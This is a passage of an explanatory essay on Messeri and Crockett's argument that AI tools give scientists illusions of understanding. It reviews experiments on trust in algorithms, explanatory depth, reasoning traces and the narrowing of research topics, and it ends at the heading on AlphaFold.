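# Messeri and Crockett's argument that AI gives scientists illusions of understanding

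## The 2024 paper and its reasons for expecting scientists to trust AI

An illusion of understanding is a mistaken belief about how much or how well a person understands something. Lisa Messeri and M. J. Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argued that AI tools can give scientists such illusions, so that science produces more while scientists understand less. Messeri is an anthropologist of science and technology at Yale University, and Crockett is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University. *Nature* published the article in March 2024 as a Perspective, a format for argument and opinion.

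Messeri and Crockett read recent publications from many disciplines on what AI could do for research, and sorted the proposals by the job each one gave to AI. They then drew on psychology, philosophy and the social study of science to predict what might go wrong in a science that relies heavily on AI. They supported these predictions with other people's experiments and ran none of their own. They did not estimate how many scientists have illusions of understanding now.

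In a 2024 Scientific American interview, *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, Messeri said the decision to write the paper came from claims that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could replace human subjects in research. Crockett, who had used machine learning for several years, described growing more uneasy as colleagues grew more excited.

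### Four roles and three illusions

Messeri and Crockett found four roles for AI in the proposals. They capitalise the names as a reminder that people chose these roles and could choose others.

- The Oracle digests the scientific literature and suggests hypotheses. A tool that searches and summarises the published papers on a question is an example.
- The Surrogate stands in for a source of data. Computer scientists have, for instance, run ChatGPT through Milgram's obedience experiment in place of human volunteers.
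- The Quant analyses data that are too large or complex for people to handle, as when a program labels the functions of thousands of proteins.
- The Arbiter judges research. It might screen manuscripts for a journal or predict which findings would hold up if someone repeated the study.

Each role creates work for the others. Surrogates would generate large datasets for Quants to analyse. Faster data collection and analysis would then mean more papers for Arbiters to judge and Oracles to summarise.

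The three illusions are errors that scientists could make while using such tools. Someone with an *illusion of explanatory depth* believes they can explain how something works in more detail than they can. Messeri and Crockett imagine a scientist who has a model that predicts an outcome with 97% accuracy and so believes they know why it occurs. The *illusion of exploratory breadth* is the belief that research covers all testable hypotheses when it covers only those that AI tools can test. The *illusion of objectivity* is the belief that an AI tool has no standpoint, or can represent every standpoint, when it reflects the standpoints of its data and makers. A standpoint is a perspective, shaped by a person's social position, training or experience, that affects what they notice and ask.

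Messeri and Crockett connect the illusions of breadth and objectivity to what they call monocultures, after the farming practice of growing a single crop. They describe a monoculture of knowing, in which one kind of question and method crowds out the others, and a monoculture of knowers, in which one standpoint does. They argue that scientists drift into both because they trust AI tools.

### Why scientists might trust AI

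The argument about trust starts from how little any one person knows. A biologist who runs a statistical test relies on statisticians to have got the mathematics right and on instrument makers to have calibrated their instruments. People deal with this by belonging to communities of knowledge, in which each member knows part of what the group knows and relies on the others for the rest. To benefit, a member has to work out who knows what and whom to believe. Messeri and Crockett call reliance on a person or tool for accurate information *epistemic trust*.

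People also place epistemic trust in machines. Messeri and Crockett cite experiments in which people trusted algorithms more when a task seemed objective, was difficult, required deliberation rather than intuition, or involved a heavy workload, and when human bias would be unwelcome. Scientific research has all of these features, so scientists are likely to trust AI and to treat it more as a colleague than as an instrument.

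The way researchers write about AI may also raise trust in it, because people tend to believe sources that seem objective and to defer to those who seem to understand a subject deeply. The proposals describe "partners" and "assistants" with superhuman reach and none of a human reviewer's favouritism.

The evidence cited on objectivity comes from consumer research. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. They ran four online laboratory studies with over 1,400 participants and two field studies with over 56,000. Boston University's summary of the research, also titled *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), describes a field study with four Facebook advertisements, which offered either dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. People clicked more often on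 the dating advice when it came from a human, but for financial advice the source made no difference. People therefore showed no preference for the algorithm even on the more objective task, which is a weaker result than "people trust AI with objective tasks" would suggest.

They also found that how objective a task seems depends partly on how it is described, which gives Messeri and Crockett more support. An advertisement for algorithmic dating advice drew more clicks when its text presented quantifiable data as the best way to choose whom to date. If a few words can make choosing a date seem more objective, years of articles describing AI as unbiased and exhaustive could plausibly do the same for peer review.

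Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, studied difficulty. In three experiments, whose hypotheses they registered in advance, 1,500 people guessed how many people were in photographs of crowds. The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. After each guess they saw some advice and guessed again. The advice came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from the average guess of 5,000 other people, or so the label said. The numbers were the same in both cases, so only the label could make a difference. Bogert and colleagues measured how far people moved:

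weight on advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who guesses 200, reads advice of 400 and settles on 300 has gone half of the way, a weight of 0.5.

In the first experiment, with 530 people, the algorithm label raised the weight by 0.11 on easy pictures and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. In the second, 514 people saw both labels, and when the analysis separated easy from hard pictures, the algorithm had a reliable advantage only on the hard ones. The extra reliance on hard pictures was small but consistent, at close to 0.04 in every experiment. Bogert and colleagues also acknowledge earlier experiments by others in which difficulty made no difference or made people rely on algorithms less.

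Those two experiments don't show misplaced trust, because the advice was always the correct count. In the third experiment, the advice on half of the pictures was twice the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, and the drop was larger when it came from the algorithm (over 0.14) than when it came from the crowd (0.11). This looks like healthy scepticism. But adding up the published regression coefficients suggests that it vanished on hard pictures, where an interaction of −0.146 cancels the extra weight (0.11) that people gave to good advice. People may notice bad output on tasks that they could nearly do themselves but miss it on tasks where they most need help, which are the tasks scientists want AI for.

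### Explanations that satisfy

Messeri and Crockett also expect scientists to trust AI tools because of the form of their output. They cite experiments in which people preferred explanations that were simple, broad, quantitative or reductive (referring to smaller parts or more basic processes). AI in the four roles is supposed to produce output with these same qualities. An Oracle would summarize a literature, a Surrogate would represent the breadth of humanity, a Quant would produce a numerical model, and an Arbiter would reduce a paper to a score for quality or replicability. People can feel that they understand something when they don't, so such output might satisfy scientists without improving their understanding.

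Messeri and Crockett rely on a 2016 paper in *Cognition* by Emily Hopkins, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Jordan Taylor for the appeal of reductive detail. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, a conference paper by the same three researchers on the same question, gives a full design and figures. In it, 259 online workers and undergraduates rated explanations of findings from six sciences on a scale from −3 to 3. One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads when other males are nearby. The good explanation was that the males are defending territory. The bad one said little more than that lizards bob their heads in the mating season. Half of the participants read versions with an added detail from a more basic science that did nothing to improve the explanation. For the lizards, the detail was that aggression goes with raised testosterone.

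The irrelevant detail raised the average rating from 1.04 to 1.26. Quality mattered far more, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. In social science, though, people rated the reductive versions lower. Weisberg told Ammerman, a writer for the University of Pennsylvania, that people can tell good explanations from bad, but that reductive detail makes either kind seem a little better.

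Even the increase in satisfaction from reductive information is in doubt. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce it in three preregistered experiments, some of which used the original materials. They suggest that the effect is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another failed replication. In that attempt, people also did not reliably prefer good explanations to bad ones, so it may have been a poor test.

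The original, narrower version of the effect, in which irrelevant brain science makes explanations in psychology more appealing, has better support. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants that found a mild effect among laypeople. But in the paper's own online study of 430 people, the brain science raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. In the 2008 study that began this line of research, neuroscience experts even rated good explanations lower when they included it. These findings count against applying the effect to scientists, at least when they work in their own field.

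### Reasoning traces and false trust

Language models allow a more direct test because they generate fluent explanations with their answers. Many also display a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text generated before the answer. The trace may not reflect how the model reached that answer.

Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, gave 559 people in the United States ten logic problems in the style of the American law school admission test, with an AI chat to help. One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer, and a third saw the full reasoning trace first and then had to press a button for the answer. Summaries raised average trust from 3.61 to 3.83 on a five-point scale, but performance was about the same, with 6.11 correct answers in the summary group and 6.18 in the answer-only group. The full-trace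 group reported similar trust, 3.80, but got only 5.46 right. Their lower score is hard to interpret because they used a different model, although Fernandes and colleagues had picked problems on which the two models scored equally.

Every group overrated itself, guessing about eight correct answers on average. Messeri and Crockett put trust at the root of the illusions, but here trust was a poor predictor of the size of the error. Once Fernandes and colleagues accounted for how interesting and exciting people found the exchange, trust no longer reliably predicted overestimation, while enjoyment still did. The two ratings overlap a good deal, so this separates their effects only roughly.

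Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people catch wrong answers. They showed five groups of 25 high school graduates eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

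| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their judgement improved. This result does not support their conclusion that traces, like one-sided explanations, persuade people regardless of whether the answer is right. Only one-sided explanations raised the acceptance of wrong answers, by about four in every hundred, and each group saw only about a hundred wrong answers in total. The main text reports no significance tests.

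Another breakdown of the same data supports Messeri and Crockett more strongly. When participants found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of the answers correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants therefore judged answers less accurately when they felt they had received a good explanation, although this is a correlation within a small group.

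Explanations from AI can also improve people's accuracy. *LLM4Trust* (2026) reports a study in which 20 volunteers answered twelve questions on trust evaluation, the task of rating how far one party can rely on another. In the study, explanations from a language model raised the volunteers' accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The figures are rough because there were so few volunteers, but they are evidence against a general rule that AI explanations raise only confidence.

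### From the public to the laboratory

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from these participants to scientists. Castelo and colleagues studied consumers, and Bogert and colleagues studied online workers counting people. For the same step, Messeri and Crockett also cite a study of service workers under pressure from customers and one of laypeople's views of impartial algorithms. Scientists are trained to check claims, and many have seen AI tools make mistakes. Boston University's summary cites an earlier finding that people who had seen an algorithm err went back to human forecasts, even when those forecasts were worse.

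Scientists often want AI for work outside their own speciality, where they are laypeople. Messeri and Crockett cite evidence that people trust AI more in fields where they lack expertise. They list whether expertise protects against the illusions as a question for future research.

Science also involves many tasks, and only some of them, such as labelling proteins, seem objective. Deciding whether a paper is important, or which question to spend the next five years on, depends on taste and experience. Going by the evidence from Castelo and colleagues, people will probably be slower to hand such decisions to an algorithm. There is therefore more reason to expect scientists to trust the Quant than the Arbiter, unless they come to see judging papers as a matter of measurement.

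The evidence may also be out of date, a problem Messeri and Crockett raise themselves when they ask, "Do empirical studies of trust in AI have an expiration date?" The experiments of 2019 and 2021 came before ChatGPT, and participants in the 2021 study reacted to little more than the word "algorithm". A researcher who has since worked with language models every day has seen both impressive results and invented references, and might trust AI either more or less than those participants did. Surveying working researchers with the same questions every year is the natural way to find out which.

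### What better models would change

Messeri and Crockett do not oppose the use of AI in science. Crockett told Scientific American that AI lets scientists ask questions they could not ask before. The article lists some low-risk uses, such as composing emails or writing code that the scientist could have written without AI, given enough time. But it adds that even competent users can contribute to a monoculture, because their increased productivity helps AI-led research spread.

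Messeri and Crockett's most contestable claim is that more accurate models will not remove the illusions, and that more humanlike ones may strengthen them. The claim is easiest to defend if believing an answer is kept separate from understanding it. A more accurate model gives scientists better reason to believe its output, but accuracy alone does not enable them to explain why the output is right, or help with questions that nobody can put to the model.

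The claim is less well supported when applied to technical remedies in general. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against each answer accepted 47% of the wrong answers, compared with 54% among people who saw no explanation. The change in the software's output may have improved users' judgement, though with 25 people per group the evidence is weak. Messeri and Crockett reject "purely technical solutions" and ask for sociotechnical ones, which address both the tools and the people who use them. A display that makes readers weigh both sides seems to meet that description.

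## The illusion of explanatory depth: overestimating how well one can explain

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), two decades before Messeri and Crockett applied it to AI. Most later experiments use some version of their procedure, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes. Participants first learned to rate understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step causal explanations of how four of them work. They then answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

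People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) reports that ratings dropped strongly at each re-rating and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. But ratings barely moved when participants had to name national capitals, retell the plot of a film or describe how to cook pasta. If they had simply been boastful, they should have overrated themselves on those tasks too.

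Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate how well they can explain things more than how well they know facts. People rarely have to give explanations, so they get little feedback on them. They also can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, whereas they either remember a country's capital or don't. And someone looking at a zipper can work out some of its mechanism on the spot, then easily mistake this for having already known it.

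The basic result holds up well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, replicated the illusion for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants. The meaning of the falling ratings is less settled. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, also found no illusion for procedures and a much smaller one for facts and narratives, but they argue that people misread the first rating question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives an example of how they could. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. If participants first rate how well they can use a thing and later how well they can explain its mechanism, their ratings will fall even if both were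 accurate.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting snow

*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) poses a bigger challenge. In the usual procedure, people re-rate only the things they have explained. Meyers and colleagues had 240 online workers rate their understanding of six devices, explain one and then re-rate all six. Ratings fell for the explained device by about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes, calculated from the published test statistic. They also fell for the five devices the participant had not been asked to explain.

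The second experiment added a control group, who copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, about half as much, so some of the classic drop comes from being asked the same question twice. The comparison most important to the original theory, between people who had explained a device and people who had explained nothing, only just reached significance (p = 0.046, one-sided). In a third experiment, the topics included snow, earthquakes and trade with China, and trying to explain one of them again lowered ratings for the others.

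Julianne Wilson's *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth* also found that explaining some devices lowered people's ratings of how well they understood others. It used a different design, in which people explained six devices and rated twelve. Wilson had predicted that ratings would drop less for the unexplained devices, but they dropped more. In a second experiment, part of the drop remained a week later, even for devices people had not seen before.

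Wilson also mentions a rival explanation of the illusion: regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme ratings to move towards the average on a second try. Regression alone cannot explain the drop, because it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, leaving the average of the whole group unchanged.

Meyers and colleagues consider two readings of their results. People may have many separate illusions, and failing at one explanation makes them suspect the rest. Or the illusion may be ordinary overconfidence, which any failure will reduce. A later thesis from the same university, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, favours a mixture, in which explaining something exposes gaps in people's knowledge of it and also has a broader effect. Its best evidence comes from using ChatGPT to score the explanations. The more people had overrated themselves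 relative to the quality of their explanations, the more their ratings fell, but only for the item they had explained. This suggests that at least part of the drop comes from people discovering a real gap. The thesis also reports an experiment in which the illusion disappeared when the items included common procedures, so the effect is more fragile than its fame suggests.

These findings matter to the argument about AI mostly as a guide to testing it. If people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain a topic, that is weak evidence that they overestimated their understanding of that particular topic. A better test would compare how well people think they can explain something with how well they can, and would include a group that explains nothing.

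### Borrowed understanding

Messeri and Crockett's argument requires that people not only overrate their own knowledge but also mistake other people's knowledge for their own, which is a risk of belonging to a community of knowledge. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding*, Sloman and Rabb (2016) told people about unfamiliar natural phenomena without explaining them. People rated their own understanding higher when they read that scientists understood the phenomenon than when they read that scientists did not yet understand it, even though they had learned nothing that could help them explain it.

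In one of the four experiments, the effect disappeared when the scientists kept their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb interpret the results as showing that people fail to distinguish what they know from knowledge they can access. More charitably, some participants may have taken "understand" to include being able to look something up. Either way, having access to knowledge seems to matter, and AI tools give scientists a great deal of access.

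In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil had some participants look up explanations online, while others did not. Everyone then rated how well they could answer questions on unrelated subjects. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, even in comparisons where the other group had read the same explanations. What they had found could not have helped them much with these questions.

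Meyers and colleagues found that failing to explain how a zipper works makes people less confident that they understand snow. Successfully looking up how a zipper works makes people more confident about unrelated topics, which looks like the reverse effect. Both results would make sense if people judge their understanding of a topic partly by how competent they feel at that moment. A tool that always has an answer could then inflate a scientist's confidence about topics well beyond the questions they asked it.

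Messeri and Crockett cite Fisher and Oppenheimer (2021) for the finding that students who answer test questions with AI assistance overestimate their own knowledge. Answering test questions with AI is closer to laboratory work than searching the internet about zippers, but it is a different skill from explaining a phenomenon.

### Tests with chatbots

The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports the most direct test, which involved 102 university students in three groups. One group asked a customised version of ChatGPT four questions and received answers the researchers had fixed beforehand. Another group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received nothing. The students predicted how well they could explain the answers, wrote their explanations and then rated them.

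The design is good because both groups read the same words, so any difference between the groups has to come from how they got the text. An ordinary comparison between a chatbot and a textbook would mix this effect with the effect of the text itself, since the chatbot might make readers overconfident by writing more fluently or leaving out the difficult parts.

The gap between prediction and later self-rating was largest in the chatbot group. Those students also wrote less accurate explanations than the students who were given the texts directly. They seem to have learned less from the same material and to have been further off about how much they had learned. Part of the wider gap could come from the poorer learning, because two students who make the same prediction will be wrong by different amounts if one learned less.

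Splitting 102 students into three groups left about 34 in each, which is few for comparing differences between ratings. The chatbot group also asked for its explanations, while the other group received them without asking, so asking may have caused the effect rather than AI. Adding a group that typed the same questions into a search engine and got the same texts would help show which was responsible.

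Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun (2025) compared language models with web search on a much larger scale, in seven experiments with 10,462 participants, though they mainly studied how deeply people learn. In *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning*, people read about a topic either in a language model's summary or through ordinary web links, then wrote advice on it for someone else. Those who read the summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, and recipients were less likely to adopt it.

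These experiments are closer to evidence against the illusion than for it. The participants who used summaries knew less, and they noticed this at least to some extent, since they reported that their knowledge was shallower. An illusion requires a gap between what people know and what they think they know, and a tool that lowers both by the same amount doesn't widen that gap. The experiments do support Messeri and Crockett's broader worry that people who use AI may understand less.

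The study of reasoning traces by Fernandes and colleagues doesn't fill this gap either. All its participants had help from an AI model, so we can't tell how much they would have overestimated their scores without it. The small preprint is still the best evidence that a chatbot itself makes the illusion worse.

### What a 97% accurate model leaves out

Scientists can also overestimate how well they can explain something when they use predictive models rather than chatbots. Messeri and Crockett's imagined scientist, whose model is 97% accurate, commits the *prediction–explanation fallacy* by treating a model built for prediction as an explanation. Even a very accurate model may have little in common with the process that produced the data.

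Suppose a barometer correctly predicts whether there will be a storm on 97 days out of 100. It works because the needle responds to air pressure, which is also linked to the weather. But nobody can cause a storm by pushing the needle down or prevent one by holding it still. The barometer's owner can predict tomorrow's weather without knowing how changing anything would affect it.

Ylikoski treats understanding as an ability that rests on knowing what depends on what, rather than as a feeling. People can show it by controlling a thing, anticipating what it will do, or explaining it, which includes answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The barometer's owner can only anticipate. Ylikoski counts anticipation as one sign of understanding, so the 97% has some value, but it is a fallacy to assume that the owner can therefore also control or explain.

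A person can make a correct prediction and still explain it wrongly. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) retell a story about Isaac Newton, who was asked in the 1690s which of three dice outcomes was most probable. Newton calculated the right answer, but then gave a verbal reason for it that would have produced wrong answers on slightly different versions of the problem.

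Crockett applied the distinction to psychology in a November 2026 talk, which Ross (2026) describes in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*. Researchers have trained AI models to closely match human performance on computerised tasks. Crockett doubted that such a model explains people's capacity to "cure cancer" or "explore outer space", because the tasks capture so little of what people do.

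None of this is unique to AI, as Messeri and Crockett acknowledge. Statisticians argued about prediction and explanation long before language models existed. AI adds models that are more accurate and harder to inspect, often used by people from other fields who can't tell when a result is too good to be true.

### Whether scientists are any different

None of the experiments above tested working scientists on their own research. Ylikoski nevertheless gives five reasons to expect the illusion among them:

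- Scientists think with the same minds as everyone else, and most of what sets their work apart, such as better instruments, does little to help them judge explanations.
- Journals have detailed rules for reporting methods and data but almost none for explanations, which authors often leave vague in the discussion section. Students get no formal training in explanation either.
- A participant who explains a zipper badly can compare the attempt with an expert's answer. At the edge of knowledge there is no such answer.
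- Much of what a field understands is spread across specialists who can't check each other's work and who have reasons to sound impressive.
- Scientists often judge a theory by what it might explain one day, which is even harder to assess.

He also suggests seven ways the error could arise. The one that fits AI best is confusing a theory with the thing it describes. Learning the mathematics of a complicated model takes years, and someone who has mastered it may feel that they also understand the economy or the cell. Another is mistaking confidence that a hypothesis is true for an understanding of why it is true, an error that an accurate AI model would encourage.

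Ylikoski acknowledges that these are hypotheses with little direct evidence, and that some of the factors could make scientists underestimate what they understand. *Understanding, fast and shallow* provides some support by citing reports of the illusion in experts as well as novices. But the original experiments found that people judge themselves well on tasks where they get regular feedback. For example, a chemist whose explanation implies that a reaction will work finds out quickly if it doesn't.

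Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from similar premises. He argues that scientists' understanding may be nearly as coarse as other people's, but science works because scientists learn to use what others understand. If so, gaps in individual understanding are normal and usually harmless. The danger with AI would be relying on output that not even experts understand.

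Sixteen years later, Keil co-wrote the essay with Shiffrin and Stigler, which argues that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and that models which predict well make this worse. Their main example is linear regression, or fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand. One trap they describe is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses when the groups are combined. In Canadian data from the 1970s, French-speaking families had more children than English-speaking ones both in Quebec (1.80 against 1.64) and in the other provinces (2.14 against 1.97). In Canada as a whole, French-speaking families had fewer (1.85 against 1.95), because 85% of them lived in Quebec, where families were smaller. A researcher who saw only the national averages could easily invent a cultural explanation for a difference that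 was reversed both inside and outside Quebec.

The essay drew several replies in 2026, and the most important objection concerns the word "illusion". Shiffrin and colleagues say that scientific understanding is rarely or never complete. But an illusion has to involve a mistake, and a physicist who knows that quantum field theory leaves questions open isn't making one. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that scientists who expect their theories to be refuted stay aware that every explanation is provisional. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Understanding Is For* that the right question is whether someone understands enough for their purpose, since an engineer and a particle physicist need to know different things about glass.

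Other critics found the essay too broad. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, call its message unobjectionable but too general to be very useful. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, fault its treatment of regression to the mean and formal models. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* objects that the essay mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of science as a whole, an objection close to the point Keil himself made in 2010.

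The critics are right that an incomplete explanation isn't necessarily an illusion. If it were, everyone would already have illusions about everything, and AI couldn't make the problem worse. Messeri and Crockett avoid this by defining an illusion more narrowly, as a false belief about one's own understanding. But the critics' answer only helps scientists who notice the gaps in their explanations, and Shiffrin and colleagues admit that it is difficult to say how often scientists do. These critics suspect that scientists are more likely to admit ignorance about something that looks complicated than about something that looks simple. If so, a huge neural network may be less deceptive than a tidy summary of its results.

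### Proofs without understanding

Mathematics shows the difference between a gap in understanding that people know about and one they don't. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The check settles whether the hypothesis is true but doesn't enable anyone to explain why.

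A mathematician who accepts the result because it was checked, and says that they can't follow the argument, knows they are taking it on trust and has no illusion of understanding it. Someone who reads a two-page summary and thinks they could reconstruct the main idea may well have one. Rozenblit and Keil's method can test this by asking them to write the idea down.

Mathematicians may be better protected from this illusion than most scientists, because they are used to not understanding each other's work. Shiffrin and colleagues remark that a professor who lectures on current results isn't surprised when only one or two colleagues attend, since nobody else could follow. Mathematics also separates proof from intuition more clearly than many sciences separate prediction from explanation. A biologist with an accurate model has nothing like a proof checker to show which part of the work is finished.

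Crockett raised a different objection to AI mathematics in the November talk. Ross reports that Crockett, discussing OpenAI's use of AI agents on unsolved problems, quoted a Dartmouth professor: "Just answering the questions is not the point." The professor was concerned with what people learn while solving a problem. They can lose that without being under any illusion, if they know that the machine did the work. How much they lose depends on what they do next, because they can still study the finished proof, and mathematicians have always learned a good deal from proofs they didn't find themselves.

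## The illusion of exploratory breadth: mistaking what AI can test for all that can be tested

A scientist can understand every result in a field and still be wrong about how much the field has left out. When Messeri and Crockett warn of an illusion of exploratory breadth, they predict both that AI will narrow research and that scientists won't notice. Either prediction could come true without the other, and almost all the evidence so far concerns the narrowing.

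### How convenient methods spread

When a method is cheaper, faster or more prestigious than the alternatives, more researchers use it, and they ask more of the questions that suit it. Messeri and Crockett give the example of social science moving onto the internet. As online studies became popular, researchers relied more on self-report, in which people describe themselves, and less on measures of behaviour, because self-report is easy to collect online.

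Suppose a psychologist wants to know what makes people generous. Asking 500 people online how much they give to charity might take an afternoon, while watching whether people stop to help a stranger might take months. If most of the field chooses the survey, it will learn a lot about how generous people say they are but little about whether they are right, even if no one has decided that behaviour is unimportant.

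Messeri and Crockett expect AI to steer scientists towards questions with numerical answers. AI tools can turn varied material, including ordinary language, into numbers that researchers can pool and compare. This strips out the context and local detail that qualitative methods such as long interviews preserve, so researchers may study fewer questions that depend on such detail. The resulting monoculture of knowing would be efficient but fragile, because a flaw in the dominant method can go undetected when few people use any other.

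Users of a tool also can't see the choices that went into it. Someone who trains a program to detect anger in social media posts has to decide which posts to include, who will label them and whether sarcasm counts. Messeri and Crockett estimate that there are dozens or even hundreds of such judgements. Other teams then adopt the program because they lack the resources to build their own, and they see only a score for anger. If they come to see it as the only way to measure anger, nobody will build the rival program that might have exposed its mistakes. Meanwhile the field publishes more results than ever, which makes it harder for researchers to notice which questions they have stopped asking.

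### Narrower topics in 41 million papers

The largest study of narrowing is Hao, Xu and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, and applied it to 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. It classified 310,957 as using AI. Researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations.

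To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same discipline, found the average position of each sample, and measured how far out its most distant paper lay:

knowledge extent = largest distance from any paper in the sample to the sample's centre

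After 1,000 repetitions, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields. The measure depends heavily on one outlying paper per sample, but AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracks how evenly papers spread across topics. Some of the clustering may come from vocabulary, since abstracts that mention neural networks resemble each other whatever they are about.

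Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics scientists study, which goes beyond what they measured. They compared AI papers with other papers, but a narrower range of topics among AI papers narrows science as a whole only if those papers replace broader work. AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, and the 4.63% figure doesn't measure how much of that broader work they replaced.

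The study also reports a 22% drop in scientists' engagement with one another, which it measures through citations. If ten papers cite the same earlier work, they form 45 pairs, and engagement is the share of those pairs in which one paper cites the other. That share was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular result without building on each other's work. But papers that cite an AI paper also span a slightly wider range of topics (3.46%) than papers that cite other work. Some of them may cite each other less because they have less in common, as when a heart specialist and a geologist borrow the same technique.

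"AI" here mostly means machine learning from before ChatGPT. The most common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and principal component analysis, which compresses data. These older methods need a lot of data, which is the most likely cause of the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was closely related to how much data a topic had, and hardly at all to its popularity or funding. A chatbot can discuss a topic that has no dataset, so it might push research in another direction, but preliminary results for the years since 2023 point to the same narrowing.

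Hao and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't establish cause. When they compared scientists at similar early stages of their careers, the advantages in papers and citations persisted, but more ambitious scientists may be quicker to take up AI.

### Ideas from AI research agents

In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) tested newer systems in the Oracle's role of suggesting hypotheses. They gave each system the titles and abstracts of five related papers and asked for a novel research idea. Four of the five systems were agents that critique and revise their own ideas and can search for more papers, and the fifth was a single prompt. The systems produced 219,655 ideas across 155 research areas in 12 fields.

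Tang and Yang measured breadth as the average distance between pairs of ideas in the same area. The distance was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for human papers, and AI ideas were narrower in every field except mathematics. They were also closer to the five starting papers (0.322) than later human papers that cited those papers (0.410). Only 10.5% of the AI ideas posed a research question that was absent from the starting papers, while 90.4% proposed a new method. This is the study's closest match to Messeri and Crockett's worry, because the systems were finding new ways to answer the questions they were given.

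The design may explain part of the gap. Each set of five papers produced about 19 ideas, so many ideas shared a starting point, whereas human authors bring different training and reading to a topic. A later paper may also cite an earlier one for a minor detail and then discuss something else.

The models were also behind the best available by late 2026. Four were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had followed with GPT-6.2 Astra by November. But these results give little reason to expect stronger models to produce a wider range of ideas. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest ideas, at 0.518 compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. It was also the only model whose ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as the human follow-on work. A scientist who wants one good idea might accept the narrowness, but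 if thousands of scientists ask the same model, they may all get much the same idea.

### AlphaFold and the neglected proteins

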